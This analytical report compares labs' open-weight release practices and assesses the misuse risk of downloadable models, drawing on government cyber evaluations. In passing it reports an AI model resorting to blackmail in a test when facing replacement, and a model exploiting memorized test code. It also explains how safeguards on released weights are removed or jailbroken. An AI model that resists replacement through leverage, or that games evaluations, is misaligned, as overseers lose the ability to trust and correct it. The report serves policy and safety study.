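The balance-of-power argument supports giving many people access to powerful AI, which a company can do through a free app without releasing weights. Zuckerberg promised only to "resume releasing some open source models soon", and most of his plans for reaching billions of people involve agents that Meta would run for them. So "everyone" in his title means roughly what Altman meant by putting AI in the hands of as many people as possible. Open weights would also keep users from depending on Meta's continued goodwill, but Zuckerberg gave this separate argument much less space than he had in 2024.

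China had become more prominent in Zuckerberg's argument. In 2024 he had worried about theft, but by 2026 Chinese labs were giving away better models than American ones. He opposed restricting foreign open models and wanted American ones to beat them, so he asked Washington to loosen restrictions on training data and to protect distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". OpenAI and Anthropic, meanwhile, were lobbying for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

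Zuckerberg left Meta's commercial interest mostly unstated. His essay never uses the word "advertising", as PPC Land noted, although advertising had brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and to reassure investors. According to the headline of *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), the essay came days after a Meta model had hacked another company, an incident Zuckerberg didn't discuss in it.

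### What Meta released in October

With Glimmer, Meta also promised that within weeks it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan described as the most advanced model Meta had on the market. It did so on 15 October, after about nine weeks. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion for any one piece of text. Two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers can run it together. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the released model was version 1.2.

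The model was Meta's best when Zuckerberg promised to open it, but not by the time Meta released the weights. Meta had since brought out Muse Spark 1.3, and *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026), published three days before the open release, introduced two stronger closed models. In the October announcement, Meta wrote, "We want everyone to have access to the best models", but it kept the weights of its best models closed. Wang was more candid, telling Bloomberg that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

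Meta did some of the safety work that a lag makes possible. It gave the open version extra safety training and said the model met the release thresholds in its safety framework. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, compared the open version with Muse Spark 1.2 and estimated that this training lowered its score by about one point on a standard index of ability. Some observers thought the training had damaged the model, because they compared it with version 1.3, which scored higher. Meta posted detailed test results with the weights but promised the full evaluation report for later, when it would be too late to recall the model.

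The licence brought back the old conditions and added tighter ones. Lambert, a researcher who has worked on Ai2's open models, lists four: products must display "Built with Muse"; a company that deploys the model and makes more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate licence; everyone must accept a list of permitted uses; and these terms also cover the model's outputs and models derived from it. Internal research and applications are allowed. Lambert expects many developers to ignore the minor terms and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

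The last condition seems inconsistent with the August essay, in which Zuckerberg argued that developers should be free to learn from anything they can observe. Lambert thinks it legally unclear whether they can safely train another model on Muse Spark Open's outputs. The revenue limit makes more sense, because Meta now sells access to Muse models through an API and a coding subscription, and a hosting company that offers the same model for less takes Meta's customers. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that giving models away didn't undercut Meta's revenue no longer held by October 2026.

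Kitson links the release to the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models, which doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude models whose licences require separate commercial terms, so Glimmer seems much more likely to qualify than Muse Spark Open.

Commercial reasons explain Meta's record best. Meta opened models when it had no model business to protect, closed them while rebuilding, and then opened the models just below its best under terms that protect its sales. Safety could justify keeping the newest model closed while testing continues, and it probably played some part. Rivalry with China explains why Meta wanted a strong American open model, but not why it limited what American companies could do with one.

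### Closed labs that open something else

Anthropic never called its models "open" and made no promise to release their weights. In its 2023 statement of views on AI safety, it wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It does disclose information about risk, through a safety framework, research on how models work inside, and long system cards that include embarrassing results. In its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, for example, it reported that the model had often resorted to blackmail in a contrived test where it was about to be replaced.

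This position is coherent, but readers have to trust a lot of what Anthropic chooses to test and report. Anthropic has sometimes been more open than its position required. In 2025 it released code for tracing the steps inside a language model, which outsiders could run on small versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They couldn't run it on Claude, because the code needs a model's weights and Claude's aren't public. Anthropic's openness about methods was useful to outsiders partly because its competitors had released models.

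Google DeepMind keeps its main Gemini models closed and has released smaller Gemma models since February 2024. It built Gemma with research and technology from Gemini, so the arrangement resembles Meta's with Glimmer and Muse Spark, but Google adopted it two years earlier and has kept to it more consistently. Google also chose its words more carefully, calling Gemma a family of "open models" instead of open source because the original terms banned some uses. In 2024 it went beyond releasing weights with Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of small networks that help researchers pick out concepts in Gemma's internal activity.

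Musk's company xAI is a more awkward case, since he was suing OpenAI for not being open. In March 2024, less than two weeks after filing his first suit, he promised to open-source xAI's model Grok that week. xAI released the weights of Grok-1 on schedule under the Apache licence, but not the training data. In February 2025 he said Grok 2 would follow once Grok 3 was stable, probably within a few months. xAI released Grok 2.5 that August, under a licence that forbids using it to train other companies' models.

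If "open source" means only downloadable weights, Musk kept both promises, though he was slow to keep one of them. In August 2025 he made a third promise, that Grok 3 would be open in about six months, or around February 2026. The table below counts only the two releases that xAI had made by then. xAI's policy has been to open old models and sell new ones. This is a form of openness, but it does little to remedy the secrecy that Musk accused OpenAI of.

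### Mistral and the Chinese developers

Mistral began in 2023 by posting a download link to its first model with almost no explanation. It soon needed revenue, and in February 2024 it launched Mistral Large as a closed model. It released the weights of Large 2 for research use only, and those of Large 3, in December 2025, under the Apache licence. In October 2026 Mistral announced Large 4. Lambert wrote on 17 October that its weights were still to come, and four days later Kitson described the model as released. An announcement is easy to confuse with a release, but a model has open weights only once those weights are available to download.

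DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have become the main suppliers of strong open weights. Lambert counted more than 20 open-weight models from Chinese companies that were better than the best Western ones before October 2026. He placed Muse Spark Open near DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and behind Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, both released that summer. He added that Western open models still win far more users than Chinese models of similar size and performance.

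DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that secrecy gave only a temporary lead, and that publishing attracted talented people and earned respect. Sutskever had made the same point about recruitment in 2016. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence and expressly allowed distillation, which Meta's October licence leaves in doubt. Releasing weights has a further advantage for a Chinese company, because foreign customers who would never send their data to a server in China can run the model on their own machines.

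These companies usually publish technical reports on how they design and train their models, sometimes in more detail than American labs provide. Several call their models "open source", but they say too little about the training data to meet the Open Source Initiative's standard. Alibaba has released dozens of Qwen models for download but has not released some of its largest, which it sells under the name Max. Moonshot has experimented with a branding requirement like Meta's, and Lambert reports that prominent open-weight developers are using revenue limits to get a share of what hosting companies earn. Chinese labs have the same problem as Meta and Mistral, because competitors can use the free models to sell the service that was meant to fund them.

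### What a fully open project releases

Ai2 has released Olmo models since 2024. It shares their weights, training data and copies saved during training, as well as the code that filtered the data and trained the models. In November 2025, it described every stage of making Olmo 3, from raw data to finished model, so that developers could start from any stage and change what followed. For example, a developer who wants Olmo to know more mathematics can take a copy saved partway through training, change the mix of texts and continue training from there. With Glimmer or Kimi K3, they can only train the finished model further.

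Open data also lets users compare a model's answers with its training text. Ai2's OlmoTrace searches trillions of words of training text for passages that match parts of the model's answer word for word. If the model gives a false date, a user can check whether the same date appears in the training text. A match doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer, but it shows where the error may have come from. Users can't make this check when a lab releases only the weights.

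Ai2 can do this partly because it has no model business to protect. Its money comes from philanthropy and, since 2025, from a project of about $150 million funded by the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia. That is a small sum by the standards of leading labs. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, about as many as Glimmer and a twenty-fifth as many as Muse Spark Open. Olmo shows that full release is technically practical, but not that a company could do it at the frontier and stay competitive, because the data and recipe are a large part of what competitors want.

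Ai2's practice comes closest to the usual meaning of "open source", but outsiders have no vote on what it builds next. Anthropic, by contrast, releases no Claude weights, but a trust whose members hold no shares in the company can choose a majority of its directors.

| Lab | Open weights | Research publication | Public transparency | Transparency to regulators | Open governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
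| Meta | Llama, from 2023; Glimmer, August 2026; Muse Spark Open, October 2026; Muse Wonder closed | Detailed paper on Llama 3, 2024 | Model cards and a safety framework | Refused to sign the EU code; in 2026 proposed giving the US government early access to models | Board to approve release criteria, announced August 2026 |
| Anthropic | None for Claude | Safety and interpretability; little on building stronger models | System cards; safety framework since 2023 | Signed the EU code, 2025 | Trust with power to choose directors, set up in 2023 |
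| Google DeepMind | Gemma, from February 2024; Gemini closed | Many papers, few details of Gemini's training | Model cards; safety framework since 2024 | Google signed the EU code, 2025 | No comparable outside power |
| xAI | Grok-1, March 2024; Grok 2.5, August 2025 | Little | Model cards and a safety framework, 2025 | Signed only the safety chapter of the EU code, 2025 | No comparable outside power |
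| Mistral | Many models from September 2023, some others closed | Papers on several models, little on data | Limited reporting on dangerous abilities | Signed the EU code, 2025 | No comparable outside power |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai | Many strong models, including R1, January 2025, and Kimi K3, July 2026; some Qwen models closed | Detailed technical reports, little on data | Uneven reporting on safety tests | Chinese rules since 2023 require filings for many public AI services | No comparable outside power |
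| Ai2 | Olmo, from February 2024 | Methods, code, data and intermediate models | Very full on how it makes models | No special arrangement | Outsiders can contribute but have no vote |

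## How does releasing weights change the risk of misuse?

Developers of closed models use safety training too, as Meta did with Muse Spark Open, but they also add other protections. Most of those protections stop working once anyone can download the weights. How much misuse follows depends on what the model can do and on what people could already do without it. The best evidence is about hacking, because British and American government institutes tested several of the strongest open models during 2026.

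### What happens to each safeguard

A model trained to refuse harmful requests still refuses them after the developer releases its weights, because the refusal behavior is part of the weights. This stops casual users who ask for something dangerous, but several known methods remove the refusals while leaving most of the model's abilities intact. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK AI Security Institute, describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for someone with the weights.

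Refusals can also fail without any tampering. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave the open model thirty openly malicious hacking requests. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that involved building exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in software to make it do something its owner never allowed. The model refused none of them. Security professionals also build exploits, to prove that a flaw is serious, so a model can't easily tell an attacker from a professional when neither explains what the exploit is for.

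Closed developers use filters to deal with some misuse. These are separate programs that read the user's messages and the model's replies and block dangerous material. The filters run on the developer's servers alongside the model. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can leave the filters out, even if the developer published them with the weights.

Developers can monitor use and ban accounts only if they control the server that runs the model. A closed developer can look across many conversations, notice that one customer is probing thousands of computers even though each request looks harmless alone, and close the account. A developer can't do this when people download the weights and run the model on their own computers.

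A closed developer can also fix a weak safeguard for everyone at once. After releasing a model's weights, a developer can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Unlike most users of ordinary software, who want security updates, people who intend to misuse a model want the old version because its safeguard is weak.

A developer can withdraw a closed model as a last resort, but it can't withdraw open weights once people have downloaded them. Deleting the download page doesn't remove the copies on private drives and other websites. If testers discover a dangerous ability six months after release, anyone who kept a copy can still use that ability.

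| Safeguard | Closed model | Weights on a user's own machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained refusals | Work, though jailbreaks sometimes get past them | Present at first, but the user can remove them |
| Input and output filters | Developer runs them on every request | Optional |
| Monitoring | Developer can search for patterns of abuse | None by the developer |
| Account bans | Developer can cut a user off | No account to ban |
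| Later fixes | Reach all users at once | Reach only users who choose the new version |
| Withdrawal | Developer can switch the model off | Impossible |

A company that hosts an open model can add its own filters, monitoring and bans, but a determined attacker can avoid that company. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 request screening, monitoring and trained refusals. Only the refusals are in the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after release.

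Keeping weights closed doesn't by itself make a model safe. Safeguards on closed models also fail, and someone who steals the weights avoids nearly all of them.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The most capable models have mostly been closed, and open models have reached a similar level some months later. That lag gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar model without safeguards.

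AISI measured the lag in two ways. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. It also put models into simulated company networks. In the most realistic of these tests, "The Last Ones", each model had ten attempts to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours.

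On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February 2026. In the simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open models it tested between January and September 2025. AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer networks than tasks. A model can also get stuck in a network because it loses track of a long plan, which is weak evidence about its hacking skill.

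CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. It likewise found that the model's hacking ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. A model gets points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the software to taking control of it. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI had turned off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure what they could do.

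The next strong open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In "The Last Ones" it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. Real networks usually have defenders watching, but the test network did not.

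Other groups compared open and closed models on larger collections of tests. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used the research group Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and found that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, *Open-weight models*, dates the finding to 16 October. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured a shorter lag on Epoch's index of general ability. Security researchers at Lyptus used 291 tasks to measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model could complete. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports their estimate for open models.

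| Measured by | What the test covered | Open models | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Several hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Lee and Barry | Index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
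| Edwards and Emberson | Index of general ability | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Lyptus | Length of hacking task | Several | About 5.7 months |

All of these lags are well under a year, but finer comparisons are unreliable. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by less in hacking than in general ability, while Epoch's figures suggest that open models trail by more in hacking. A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. Lyptus found that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. On that trend, an open model 5.7 months behind can complete tasks only about half as long.

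### GLM-5.3 and the time defenders had

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. It gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. By late September, Anthropic researchers thought an open model, GLM-5.3, had reached a similar level. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models and reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

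*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), an article on a web-hosting company's blog, reports that the model GLM-5.3 produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference could easily be chance. Both models failed far more often than they succeeded, but an attacker who runs a model on their own machine can keep trying.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells closed models, Z.ai's are cheaper, and a finding that open models are dangerous could win it customers and favourable regulation. Its findings therefore need outside confirmation, and there is plenty for GLM-5.3's abilities. Fasano and colleagues cite CAISI's assessment of 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double that of GLM-5.2, as the news site 日本時事新聞 reported in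 *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios modelled on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model. The evidence that Claude's safeguards held up, however, comes from Anthropic testing its own product with simple attacks. More skilled attackers might do better.

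Defenders had about 143 days to prepare between the release of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) gives 7 April as the release date for Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold the weights back for two weeks, so they came out around 28 August. Those with access to Mythos Preview used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Organisations outside the programme had no such head start, though they benefited whenever a partner repaired software they also used.

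The figure of 143 days assumes that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. Epoch's hacking index suggests that it instead matched models from January or February 2026, six to seven months before its own release and before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend. If the index is right, GLM-5.3 had caught up only with the models just before that jump, and in late August there was still time to prepare for Mythos-level hacking.

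Much of the disagreement comes from what each test counts as hacking, since finding a flaw is different from building an exploit that uses it. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own figures. On CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, scored 83.8%, so by that measure there was no gap left. But on ExploitBench, Mythos 5 led by 78.0% to 54.4%. The lag can disappear even sooner on narrower tasks. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that the older GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos at detecting one common type of flaw, in which a website fails to check whose records a user is opening.

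Anthropic looked mainly at building exploits, while Epoch's index combines about fifteen benchmarks, so being unusually good at exploits raises a model's score less on Epoch's index. The measured lag also depends on timing. Closed models sometimes improve in jumps, so comparing an open model with the closed models available just before a jump gives a short lag. AISI cautions that its estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large gains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

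Test results also depend on how the test is set up. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete 10.5-hour tasks, up from 3.1 hours, when allowed to write five times as much text. Two reports published about two weeks apart gave GLM-5.2 different ExploitBench scores, 21.4% and 24%. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 used code memorized in training in roughly 80% of the successful bug-finding runs Irregular examined. Because the original program was in its training data, the model could sometimes identify what the testers had changed. Such a score overstates how well the model would do on unfamiliar code, although Irregular has seen closed models use memorized code too.

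### The marginal-risk test, applied to exploits

None of these scores measures how much harm a release adds, because attackers already have other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a six-step test for this added harm, or marginal risk, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They found that earlier studies of misuse usually left out some of the steps.

An experiment on the Firefox browser is a good case for trying the test. Firefox's developers write their code in public, so a fix for a security flaw can become public before users receive the update. An attacker can study the fix to work out what was wrong. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model GLM-5.3 do this. It produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, and a victim would have to click only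 once.

The first step of the test is to define the threat, meaning who would do what to whom. For example, a criminal with a few thousand dollars and little experience with exploits might want to break into the computers of people who haven't updated Firefox yet. A hostile state would be a different threat because it already employs people who can do this.

Some of the risk exists without the model. Skilled attackers studied software patches by hand long before language models, and criminals also have easier methods, such as tricking people into giving away passwords. Earlier AI tools seem to have added little to this risk. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (June 2026) described the AI-made exploits found in real attacks as still poor.

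The third step is to list the defences already in place. Browsers update automatically and are designed to isolate web pages from the rest of the computer, and many companies run software that looks for intrusions. The list also includes the safeguards on closed models, because they may stop the criminal from renting a stronger model.

The next step in the test is to look for evidence that the release adds something. GLM-5.3 seems to add quite a lot over earlier open models, given that Kimi K3 never ran its own code using any of the 41 Chrome flaws. It probably also adds something over closed models with safeguards, if Anthropic's results are right. The best evidence would come from giving people of equal skill and budget GLM-5.3, an older open model, a safeguarded closed model or no AI, and comparing their results. Tests of what a model can do by itself don't provide that comparison.

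Blanco reports Lambert's observation that by 6 October nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of known attacks is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but it can't rule out a smaller or slower increase in attacks, because the weights had been out for less than six weeks and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine.

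The fifth step is to ask how easily people could defend against the new risk. The remedy here is fairly clear. Firefox's developers can shorten the time between publishing a repair and sending it out, and they can use similar models to look for flaws first. These defences work less well for organisations that update slowly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, who pointed out that a hospital can't change tactics as fast as a ransomware gang, which can do so in a week.

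Finally, the test requires analysts to state their uncertainties and assumptions. Here, these include whether the $1,000 covers the time of an expert who sets the model up, and whether an inexperienced criminal could manage the rest of the attack, such as delivering the link and avoiding detection. The added risk also depends on how soon another lab would have released an equally good model. If one would have done so in October, GLM-5.3 brought the risk forward by a couple of months.

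On balance, GLM-5.3 probably added risk in this case, mostly by helping people who couldn't have built such exploits themselves. Nobody has shown how large the increase is. Computing costs are unlikely to deter many of these people. AISI estimated that a full run on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed Opus models.

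One weakness of the marginal-risk test is that each release changes the baseline for the next. Once GLM-5.3 is public, a slightly better open model adds only slightly more risk, and so does the one after that. Each release in a series could pass the test, even if together they made public an ability that no lab would have released in one step. Analysts can partly correct for this by measuring a new model against the situation a year or two earlier, as well as last month's.

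### What is known about biology

The other misuse that worries developers most is help with making biological weapons, and the evidence on it is much thinner. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a set of sensitive biological questions. It answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were right. It also left the model's trained refusals in place, so its figures are a minimum for what someone could get after removing them.

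Earlier studies show why a baseline is important. In 2023, Gopal and colleagues asked people at a hackathon to find out how to obtain a pandemic virus using a version of Llama 2 without its safeguards, and some found much of the information they needed. Kapoor and colleagues objected that the study had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND, a research institute, included such a group in a 2024 exercise and found no significant difference between the attack plans of teams with and without a language model. The models it tested were far weaker than the ones people can download now, so the result is poor evidence about GLM-5.3.

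Tests of hacking can't fill this gap. A tester or an attacker can see within seconds whether an exploit works, and the attacker can then have the model try again. Someone trying to make a pathogen needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and finds out much more slowly what went wrong. These obstacles may make a model's help less useful than it appears. But a successful biological attack could kill a great many people, and a software update can't undo that harm. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results, so a six-month lag in hacking doesn't support firm conclusions about the lag in biology.

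### Can developers make release safer?

The simplest precaution is to delay releasing the weights. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in the two weeks before it released the weights, while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. It also published a record of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this short delay with the lasting limits at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at exploits.

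A two-week delay before releasing weights is long enough to repair some flaws and to cancel the release if testers find something alarming. It did little for GLM-5.3's safeguards, given how easily Anthropic got past them a month later. A delay can be more useful if outsiders report their findings before it ends. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have cancelled the release.

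Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI took the more demanding precaution of fine-tuning it for harmful uses, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025). For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, OpenAI trained it to solve security puzzles with software tools. Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. At biology, gpt-oss was perhaps slightly better than existing open models.

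This is a much better test than asking whether the released model refuses, because it measures what an attacker could turn the weights into. The conclusion also seems to have held up reasonably well, because far stronger open models have since appeared. But such a test covers only the training methods that the developer thinks of and can afford, while the weights stay available as methods improve. GLM-5.3 shows how much a model can still improve. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, Xu reported in *China's Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models*, so its doubled ability to develop exploits came from further training. Z.ai has more skill and computing power than most attackers, but a well-funded group could also have started from the public GLM-5.2 weights.

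Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing texts about it from the training data. A user can't restore this knowledge just by removing the model's refusals, because the model never learned it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. They then tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. The filtering didn't noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

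This is the most promising result for a protection that lasts after release, but the models were small, and larger ones may be able to infer more of the missing information from the data that remains. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so a model that can search the web may be able to look up what was filtered out. Filtering also suits biology much better than hacking, because a developer can leave out specialised papers on pathogens without much loss, while a model learns to attack software largely by learning how software works. For hacking, a more practical step is to avoid training the model specifically for that skill. Z.ai did the opposite and trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, Axios reports.

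Filtering also requires labelling enormous amounts of text, and some of the labels will be wrong. Modular training is meant to deal with this. The developer sets aside part of the model's weights for a dangerous subject, and only those weights change when the model trains on text labelled with that subject. Text on the subject that the labelling missed tends to draw on the same weights, so much of what the model learns from it is stored there too. The developer deletes that part before release. In principle, it could keep the complete model for approved users, such as vaccine researchers, and give everyone else the reduced one.

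Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested a version of this in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) by removing biology from a small model trained on English Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, their method offered a better tradeoff between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than filtering did. Restoring the biology took seven times as many training steps as it did after a method that removes knowledge from a finished model. This improvement may not be enough to stop an attacker if the original number of steps was small. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a model as large as GLM-5.3, where dangerous and useful knowledge may be harder to separate.

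## Do open weights improve outside scrutiny and spread power?

Supporters of open weights accept that release adds some risk but argue that the benefits outweigh it. They made that case in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. The signatories asked the government not to restrict open weights prematurely, at a time when some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies and credited Microsoft with shepherding the letter, while Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led it.

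OpenAI and Google signed the letter, although both keep their strongest models closed. Signing required little of them, because the letter contains requests to policymakers and does not commit any company to release anything. On 17 August, soon after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president warned that open models with such hacking skill would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

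Anthropic was the only leading American lab that declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

### Five claims and Amodei's answers

The signatories' first claim is that open weights let a start-up, university or public agency build on an advanced model without training one or paying a leading lab's prices for every task. These organisations can use small specialised models for routine work and save the expensive ones for hard problems. Amodei agreed, and called open models "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them. But he limited this to models without dangerous capabilities, and didn't say at what point capabilities become dangerous.

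They also argued that open weights increase competition. Many companies can host, adapt and sell the same model, so they compete on price and service, as do their suppliers of chips and computing. Amodei accepted this "at least for some use cases".

He agreed without reservation about user control. An organisation that holds the weights keeps control of its data and the model, whatever happens to the developer. Axios reports that US export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks that summer. A customer running a downloaded model would have kept access to it.

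The signatories and Amodei disagree about security. The signatories wrote that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and rehearse attacks. They added that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, whereas many researchers can examine an open model, find its faults and develop safeguards. Amodei doubted that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

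The signatories hadn't put it quite that strongly. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and that open models broaden defence, which could be true even if attackers gained more. But their case against restrictions depends on the stronger claim, at least for the most capable models, because helping defenders somewhat would be a poor reason to release a model that helped attackers more.

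Amodei instead proposed requiring safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether the model does what its developers intend). Less capable models, including most from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

### The charge of self-interest

Critics say that Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of open models because those models compete with Claude. In November 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to an Anthropic report on hacking by writing that people seeking "regulatory capture" (rules shaped to suit the companies they govern) were using dubious studies to scare politicians into regulating open models out of existence.

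Amodei answered that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". He argued that a ban wouldn't make anyone safer, because the people likely to attack others with a model are mostly not legitimate US businesses. He was more worried that an authoritarian government might train a model more powerful than America's, possibly in secret, which would be a threat whether or not anyone released the weights. So in addition to the tests, he wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation of American models.

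All three measures would also help Anthropic. Fewer chips and less distillation would slow its Chinese competitors, and open models would have more trouble passing a safety test even if it were the same for every model. A closed model can pass partly because of filters on the developer's servers, but realistic testers of an open model have to assume that users will remove its safeguards. Testing open models this way measures the risk fairly, but it also means that mandatory testing could end up prohibiting the strongest ones. That depends on what happens to a model that fails, which Amodei's post doesn't cover.

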